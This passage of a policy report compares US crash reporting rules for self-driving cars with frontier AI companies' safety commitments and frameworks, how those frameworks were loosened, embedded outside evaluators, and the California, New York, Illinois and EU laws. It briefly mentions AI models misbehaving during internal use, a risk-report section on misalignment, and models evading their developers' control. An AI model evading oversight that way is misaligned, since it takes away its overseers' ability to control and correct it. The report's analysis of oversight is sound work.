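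Only one of the 16 crashes caused an injury, a minor one that needed no hospital treatment. Most of the evidence probably came from the monthly reports on less serious crashes, which companies do not have to file for Level 2 systems. If NHTSA had collected reports only on serious crashes, it might have had to wait until a car using Avride's software seriously injured someone.

On 20 August, NHTSA received Avride's recall of 223 vehicles. Cars running software older than version RC-01-05 could change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance, and Avride was to update the whole fleet by the end of the month. The recall came 106 days after NHTSA opened its investigation, which is quick for NHTSA, whose defect inquiries usually take 4 to 18 months. Avride runs its own fleet and can fix its cars remotely with new software, so its recall was much simpler than one that requires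 thousands of owners to visit a dealer.

### Cruise: what happened when a company left out the worst part

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the type of collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour while she was trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

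NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), which took effect on 15 May that year, required Cruise to report within one day. Cruise staff met federal, state and city officials on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then. Staff tried to show officials the full video but had trouble with the internet connection in some meetings, and they did not mention the dragging aloud.

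Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for self-driving cars, said Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the first stop, and that the department learned about the rest from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the department the whole video. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, did not get a full account for about two weeks. Journalists saw a clip that ended before the dragging began.

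Four authorities acted against the company:

| Authority | What it did | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment in October 2023 | No fine |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Approved a penalty in June 2024 for withholding information about the crash | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Agreed a consent order in September 2024 over the incomplete crash reports | $1,500,000 |
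| US Department of Justice | Agreed in November 2024 to defer prosecution after Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 |

The penalties total $2,112,500. NHTSA's penalty was about 1% of the maximum in the current order, and small for a subsidiary of General Motors. The consent order also required Cruise to produce a plan for better reporting and to give NHTSA regular information on its fleet, including the miles driven.

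The suspension did far more damage than the fines because it ended Cruise's driverless service in its main market. The company then stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The missing sentences in Cruise's reports were not the only cause, since the car had also behaved dangerously and the business was already losing a lot of money. The state could suspend Cruise's service because it issued the permits. NHTSA can fine a company or order a recall, but it has no general operating permit to withdraw.

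The mandate changed Cruise's legal position. Cruise withheld the dragging from both NHTSA and journalists, but only the omission from its reports to NHTSA broke the crash reporting order. The written report also gave prosecutors a dated document to compare with the video. If Cruise had instead left the dragging out of a voluntary safety self-assessment, it would have broken no reporting duty, although prosecutors could still have considered general laws against deception.

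The case offers less reassurance that misleading reports will be detected. This crash happened in the middle of a city and badly injured someone, and several agencies were asking for the video. A company that gave a misleading account of a minor collision on an empty road would be much less likely to be caught.

### What the reports leave out

NHTSA received 14 comments, four of them from the same person, when it asked to renew its approval for the reports in 2026. Most supported keeping the order but wanted changes. NHTSA replied in May and kept the order unchanged.

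The most important gap is mileage. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can work out a crash rate from the published reports. When NHTSA opened its investigation, for example, Avride said that its incidents per mile had steadily fallen. That may well be true, but nobody can check it using the reports.

NHTSA answered that the order is an "early-warning mechanism" for defects and was never meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. This defends the order well as a tool for investigators, who can learn that a car steers into nearby vehicles without knowing how often it does so. It is a weaker answer to the public and to state officials, who want to know whether one company's cars are safer than another's or than human drivers. An operator that tracks its robotaxis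 could also supply a monthly mileage figure with little effort.

Even with mileage data, comparisons between Level 2 systems would be unreliable, because companies report only the crashes they know about. Some cars send their maker detailed data within moments of an airbag deploying. Other makers may hear about a crash only if the owner complains, and may never learn that the system was on. NHTSA warns on its web page about the order, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a company with better data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

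Consumer Reports (2026), the non-profit product-testing organisation, told NHTSA that Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, but had not designed the data feed to transmit information about crashes. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later, when federal investigators contacted it. The order allowed both delays, since the time limit for reporting started only when Ford had notice of a crash. Consumer Reports wanted any company technically able to monitor its vehicles to be required to identify their crashes.

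NHTSA kept its broad definition and pointed out that notice can come from any source, not only from the car. That is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because the definition requires a company to act on any notice it receives but not to look for crashes. A carmaker that builds a good crash-detection system therefore has to file more reports, has more of its crashes published and is more exposed to penalties than one that waits to be told. NHTSA could remove this incentive only by requiring companies to make some minimum effort to find out about crashes.

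The order also doesn't cover near misses. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Operators don't have to report these failures, or cases where a car blocks an ambulance, unless the car contributes to an impact. NHTSA objected that reports of near misses would add to the burden on companies. A better argument for its position is that people can usually agree on whether a car hit something, while a near miss depends on someone's judgement of how near it was. Requiring reports only for a shorter list of clear events, such as passing a stopped school bus, would avoid most of that difficulty.

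Redaction limits what outsiders can learn from the crashes companies do report. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist and the operator claims confidentiality for the narrative, the public can see the place, month and severity, but perhaps not what the car was doing or why. Consumer Reports argued that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, count as a trade secret. NHTSA replied that federal law forbids it to release business information properly claimed as confidential, even to state governments, and that it would keep reviewing what companies had redacted. The law does prevent NHTSA from releasing genuine secrets, but the agency decides how strictly to test each claim.

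Some commenters wanted independent verification of the reports. NHTSA said this would delay urgent information and that it already checks reports against police records, news stories and consumer complaints. The delay is a good reason not to verify reports before companies file them, but checking a sample afterwards would not hold them up, and the Cruise case suggests that such checks would be worth some extra cost.

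NHTSA also rejected requests to reduce the reporting duty. One commenter wanted to drop Level 2 systems from the order, but the agency answered that reports on those systems had informed numerous investigations. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had asked for a reporting deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days.

### A gap in the paperwork approval

The order's legal force also depends on OMB approval, which NHTSA appears to have let lapse in 2026. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to respond to a federal request for information unless it carries a valid OMB approval number.

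OMB approved the crash reports for three years on 6 March 2023. NHTSA published its first notice about renewing that approval on 4 March 2026, and then had to take public comments for 60 days before it could apply. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) described the approval as current and asked to extend it. By 26 May the agency was asking for the "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" collection. The obvious explanation is that the approval ran out in between. OMB's *Appendix D* (2024) defines failing to apply for renewal before the expiry date as a violation of the act.

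The crash reporting order did not expire, because NHTSA issued the current version on 24 April 2025 for three years. But a company that failed to report a crash while OMB's approval was lapsed would have had a strong defence against a penalty. As of the May notice, OMB had not restored the approval, and the public had another 30 days to comment, so the lapse probably continued until at least late June.

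Companies seem to have kept reporting anyway. The Machine Record, for instance, lists an Avride report of a crash in Austin in May 2026. Companies had good reasons to continue, since NHTSA still had other powers over them and they would have gained little by stopping for a few months. Still, the agency had weakened a duty backed by penalties of up to $139 million just by missing a filing date.

### Plans for a permanent rule and driving tests

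NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation. Under the order, the duty to report crashes ends in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it, and the agency can narrow the duty by amending the order, as it did in 2025. A regulation would have no end date, and NHTSA would normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments before weakening it. The same procedure makes a regulation slower to create, and NHTSA is already late with a number of other rules. It has told commenters that they can comment again on the scope of the reports if it publishes a proposal.

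The US Department of Transportation separately plans to set requirements for how well the cars drive. In its national strategy of September 2026, the department promises "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency", according to *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. The department accused the Biden administration of years of inaction on self-driving cars, although NHTSA first issued the crash reporting order under that administration.

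Because the strategy isn't binding, NHTSA will have to set the standards through rulemaking. According to OMB's agenda of planned rules, the agency intends to identify "behavioral competencies", the driving skills a self-driving car needs, and to test them in ways that are objective, practicable and repeatable. In 2021, Owens thought it was too early for such tests. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's current head, told Bloomberg in July 2026 that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements.

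Morrison hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA scheduled only an advance notice for October 2026, in which it would ask the public how to assess the cars. After that, it would normally have to publish a proposal, take more comments and issue a final rule. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for self-driving cars.

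NHTSA also wants to measure whether each driving skill improves safety on the road. To do that, it will need to know how far the cars drive as well as how often they crash, but it recently declined to add mileage to the crash reports.

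## What frontier AI companies have promised, and what they have done

Frontier AI companies have promised far more than NHTSA ever asked of self-driving car companies. A carmaker that wrote a safety self-assessment only had to describe its work. At the White House in 2023 and a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI developers promised governments that they would look for dangerous abilities in their models, protect the models from theft and, in the worst case, not build them. Neither joint statement named anyone to check that the companies kept these promises. Most of the leading companies have also written their own safety frameworks.

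### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023. That September the White House (2023) announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024. Some of the 16 mostly build products on other companies' models. Neither xAI, the French developer Mistral nor any Chinese developer has signed.

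The commitments were meant to be temporary. The companies intended to honour them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House document that sets them out, calls them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. President Biden's executive order on AI has since been revoked, but nobody has withdrawn the commitments.

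Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to models not yet released. The July text covered generative models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that trailed the leaders could read this as covering none of its products. For the September signatories, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best one, so that a trailing company's next, more powerful model would be covered.

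The most thorough study of what the companies did next is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues in August 2025. The team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

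The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple bottom with 13%.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To attack their own models, and have outsiders do so, in search of biological, cyber and other risks | 35% |
| Information sharing | To work towards sharing information about risks with governments and each other | 53% |
| Model-weight security | To restrict access to unreleased weights, store them securely and watch for insider threats | 17% or 23% |
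| Outside reports of flaws | To offer bounties or prizes to people who find weaknesses | 34% |
| Marking AI content | To develop watermarks or similar labels for generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | To publish each major new model's abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on social risks | To study bias, protect privacy and children, and support safety teams | 55% |
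| Society's greatest challenges | To build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The paper gives two average scores for the commitment to protect weights, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results table. The entire difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in one place and full marks in the other.

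A zero means that the team found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove a breach. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their weights, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish much. Low scores on that commitment are therefore the strongest evidence of a breach. Only five of the 16 companies got the point for reporting safety evaluations. But Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, which may not have been powerful enough for the commitment to apply.

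High scores can also be misleading. Half the companies got full marks on watermarking because they don't develop models that generate audio or images. All 16 passed the indicator on joining a forum for sharing safety standards because they belonged to the same US government consortium. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

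The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. To test this, they would have needed scores from before the companies signed.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government listed 16 companies, including several that had not signed the White House commitments: xAI, Mistral, Zhipu of China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung of South Korea. It had added more names by February 2025, according to the update log of its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The list eventually reached 20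 companies.

These commitments went further than the American ones. According to the full text in AGORA (2024), an online archive of AI policy documents, each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain how it would stay below them. It committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below them. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A company could change its approach later, but it had to tell the public why.

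The provisions on checking were much weaker. A company had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing its risks. It could also withhold commercially sensitive information if the company itself judged that the harm from disclosure would be out of proportion to the benefit to society.

Still, a promise to publish a document by a set date is easy to check, and not every company kept it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found frameworks from 12 companies and named six signatories without one: Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that did not publish one. The other two are probably IBM and Samsung, which signed but appear on neither of the first paper's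 lists. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's most important developers, never signed.

All 20 AI companies had promised to publish, and 12 of them (60%) did. The rate for the self-driving companies' safety self-assessments was 46%, but NHTSA had only invited those companies to publish.

### What the safety frameworks say

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of conditional promises. For example, if a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stronger protections against misuse and theft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. These frameworks let a company commit to expensive safeguards before it knows when it will need them, and give outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

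That only works if the conditions are clear. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. At least one researcher scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, and two others reviewed the results. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

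The next table sets these grades beside the White House scores for the eight companies in both studies, and for xAI.

| Company | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | Strength of the company's own framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
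| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% |

The two studies graded companies by different standards, so the drop from the first column to the second doesn't mean that companies behaved worse in 2025. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any adequate sign of action on some loosely worded promises. Stelling and colleagues compared the wording of a young industry's policies with the practice of industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, and they call their benchmark aspirational. They also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%, so that grade deserves some scepticism.

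A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its rivals would score 54%, triple the median. For example, OpenAI and Naver give their boards a clear role in overseeing AI risk, G42 promises annual external audits, and Anthropic has an executive responsible for carrying out its policy. Seven of the 12 companies have no provision for internal audit.

The frameworks are weakest on the commitments that would constrain companies most. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least half marks for explaining how they will decide whether to release a model. But all 12 scored under 25% for defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they will accept, and most use phrases such as "may consider" when they discuss a pause. OpenAI leaves every final decision to its leadership, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

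Some companies also measure their risks against those of their competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. This makes some sense, because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But each company's standard then depends on everyone else's. If one developer releases a model that helps people attack power grids, the next can release a similar model and say that it has added little risk.

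Stelling and colleagues graded written policies, so a company would score well for a detailed policy even if it ignored it, and badly for a vague one even if its engineers were careful. xAI did something close to ignoring its policy in July 2025. It had committed in its framework to sharing its evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and tests.

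### How companies have loosened their frameworks

When xAI released Grok 4, the version of its framework in effect was a draft from February 2025. The draft included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, which xAI published that August, had no such thresholds. xAI also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed a promise to notify the police immediately in certain cases to a statement that it "may notify" them.

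Google DeepMind made similar changes between the second and third versions of its framework. The second version defined one danger level as AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. The third version compares the acceleration with unspecified "historical rates". It also replaces the names of the three internal councils that reviewed the company's decisions with "appropriate governance function", and allows the company to consider how little risk a model adds relative to competitors' models.

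Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes. Some of the changes may have been sensible, since a bad threshold is worth removing. But both companies had agreed in Seoul to give public reasons for changing their approach, so an unexplained change is arguably a breach even if it is an improvement.

Anthropic is more open about its changes and has made some of the largest. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed ASL-3, its security standard for more dangerous models, to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic describes the change in its public log as a minor revision of a footnote. It relaxed the requirement shortly before it first applied ASL-3 protections to a model that same month.

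The log also shows that Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, a delay it disclosed in October 2024. Anthropic said the extra time had allowed its staff to do better tests, and it extended the limit to six months. The delay was trivial, and few companies would have volunteered the information. But Anthropic was able to extend its own deadline, which a carmaker that files a crash report late can't do.

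On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level. The new version replaces that commitment with safety goals on which Anthropic will publicly grade itself. Anthropic (2026) describes these as goals rather than "hard commitments".

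Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, the US government had become less interested in AI safety. Third, Anthropic might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which the RAND research institute judged that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition".

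The first reason is a good argument for rewriting the thresholds. The third is a much weaker argument for dropping the pause, because the pause was meant for situations in which Anthropic couldn't build the safeguards in time. Competition is a better explanation. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals did not, less careful companies might end up with the most powerful models. But Anthropic could have foreseen that in 2023, when it made the promise.

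According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought that it had broken its word by changing the policy. Strictly speaking, Anthropic amended the policy before it reached the levels at which the hardest requirements would have applied. The Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks it can't control is more of a problem, because Anthropic remains a signatory. Anthropic has met the duty to explain itself, and has done so at length. It later clarified that it is still free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this is much weaker than a promise to pause.

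The policy had some effect while it was stricter. Anthropic says it developed better filters against chemical and biological weapons to meet the ASL-3 standard. It has also strengthened parts of the new version, and now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Since April 2026, a trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request an outside review of these reports and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. By July 2026 the policy was on its fifth version since the February rewrite, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

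### Letting outsiders in

Companies have recently made their most substantial new promises about verification. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what the White House calls "Super Intelligence". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed voluntary commitments in 2023, aren't on the list.

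The accord is not legally binding, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, although the White House is considering whether to give it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This is a little harsh, because the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and two of them soon announced such arrangements.

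Outside testers had previously seen little beyond a finished model, often shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and a model that misbehaves then could do serious damage inside the company. The danger also depends on whether staff monitor the model and respond to warnings, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. The argument is sound, though Apollo, as a testing organisation, stands to gain from deeper access.

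METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had already tried out broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was going further by giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

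In 2025, OpenAI set out a general policy on outside testing in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company within agreed limits.

Both companies keep some control over what the assessors publish, though less than before:

| Arrangement | What the company can do to the published findings |
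|---|---|
| METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to review and approve the post |
| METR's review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic can redact non-public information, but METR can disclose that it did so and whether the findings depended on it |
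| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic removed less under the veto, although it was the wider power. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the veto and reported that Anthropic removed nothing, but they had seen only the company's internal risk report. A few weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on its new access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. Assessors who see more confidential information will have more that they can't publish.

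Readers of that assessment have METR's main conclusions, which METR says it could share freely, and a table describing what it had to leave out, but they can't check the reasoning behind the conclusions. Anthropic decides what to redact from an assessment of itself, while NHTSA makes that decision for crash reports. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, and an independent referee could confirm it without showing the evidence to competitors.

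Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also points out that METR has too few staff and acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. The point about authority is correct and important, since a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. But METR can still be useful without that authority. It told the public that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, which Anthropic would have been unlikely to disclose on its own. People would also notice if Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report.

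### How a promise can acquire legal force

A company that breaks a safety promise can still be taken to court. US law provides at least four ways to do this, all of which lawyers developed for other purposes. Some governments have also passed laws that require the companies they cover to have safety frameworks.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The FTC has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. Facebook, now Meta, settled one such case in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement. This sequence is typical because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. State attorneys general enforce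 similar laws, and some can seek penalties immediately, up to $2,500 per violation under California's unfair competition law.

Regulators have used these powers to investigate frontier developers' products, but not their safety frameworks. The FTC was already engaged in AI rulemaking and enforcement when the companies signed at the White House, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). That same month, news outlets reported that the FTC had demanded information from OpenAI, including about false statements ChatGPT made about real people. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general began investigating whether Meta had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools.

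A safety framework would be harder for a regulator to challenge. The regulator could disprove only its precise claims, such as a statement that the company tests every model for biological risks before release. The regulator would also have to show that the claim mattered to people choosing a chatbot. Few of them read safety frameworks, though business customers may be more likely to do so.

Investors can also sue over misleading statements. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must prove that the company misled them about something important to a reasonable investor, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bring its own cases without proving reliance or loss. In March 2024 it penalized two small investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI. The nearest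 precedent involving the owner of a frontier developer is about privacy. In 2024 Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to pay $350 million to shareholders who accused it of concealing a security flaw in its Google+ social network. A developer would face a similar claim if it told investors it followed its safety framework while its executives knew otherwise, and its share price fell when the truth came out.

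A customer suing for breach of contract must show that the promise was part of a binding agreement and that the company broke it. To recover more than a token sum, the customer must also show that the breach caused a loss. A policy on a company's website usually isn't part of any agreement. Elon Musk's first suit against OpenAI, filed in February 2024, ran into a similar problem. Musk alleged that OpenAI had broken a founding agreement to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and OpenAI replied that no such agreement existed. He withdrew the suit that June and later brought a broader one. A customer can avoid a dispute over whether an agreement exists by writing the safety tests into its purchase contract.

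Negligence law could reach further, because the injured person doesn't need to have read the promise or bought anything. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. Courts look at industry practice to decide what is reasonable. If most leading developers test their models for a danger, a developer that skips the test will have trouble defending itself. Its own framework can also be evidence that it knew of the danger and had a way to reduce it.

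People have already brought negligence claims against a frontier developer. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had cut short its safety testing to release the model sooner. OpenAI denies responsibility. Such a claim would be much harder to bring over a catastrophe like a biological attack, because the attacker's crime would come between the developer's failure and the injury. The developer also might not have enough money to compensate the victims.

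The first three routes give companies a reason to be vague, since a precise promise is easier to use against them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, so a cautious lawyer would approve of xAI's switch to "may". Vagueness helps less against a negligence claim, because the court asks what a reasonable developer would have done. Companies also can't protect themselves by lowering their standards together. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat owner lost barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

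## What the laws on frontier AI require

California, New York and Illinois have made safety frameworks compulsory for the largest frontier developers. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models create. The state laws grew out of the voluntary commitments. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York's legislature adopted almost the same finding.

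California and New York had both considered stricter bills. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He signed SB 53 a year later. An analysis by the California Legislature describes SB 53 as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a replacement without that ban and signed it on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts. Much of the final text matches California's word for word. Illinois followed the same template in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence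 Safety Measures Act.

### The four laws side by side

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations for the heaviest duties |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
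| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report incidents | As in California, plus registration | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Test models, assess and reduce risks, secure models, report incidents |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency, attorney general and private auditors | The European Commission's AI Office |
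| Who can seek the main penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

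All four laws use computing power as a rough measure of how capable a model is. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years to reach the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 such chips would need about a month. The states count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, so the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have the heaviest duties in Europe and none under the state laws.

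The state laws are about "catastrophic risk", which they define narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that harms users one at a time falls outside this definition.

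The EU uses a broader term, "systemic risk", which covers risks from the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, including effects on public health, safety, security and fundamental rights, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

### A company's own rules, backed by a penalty

Under all three state laws, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the protections it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased weights and its handling of risks from models that staff use internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

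This is meta-regulation, and the words "comply with" mean the developer must follow its framework as well as write it. If a developer promises in its framework to test for biological risks before every release, and it skips the test, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. The state doesn't have to show that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed.

The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about the company's compliance with its framework. Under SB 53, the attorney general needs to show only that the statement was materially false or misleading. An ordinary deception case would also require showing that the statement mattered to people choosing a chatbot. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

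Several things that companies have done would now be risky under SB 53. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, but a large developer must now publish a report when it releases a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework, as Google DeepMind and xAI did in 2025, must now publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

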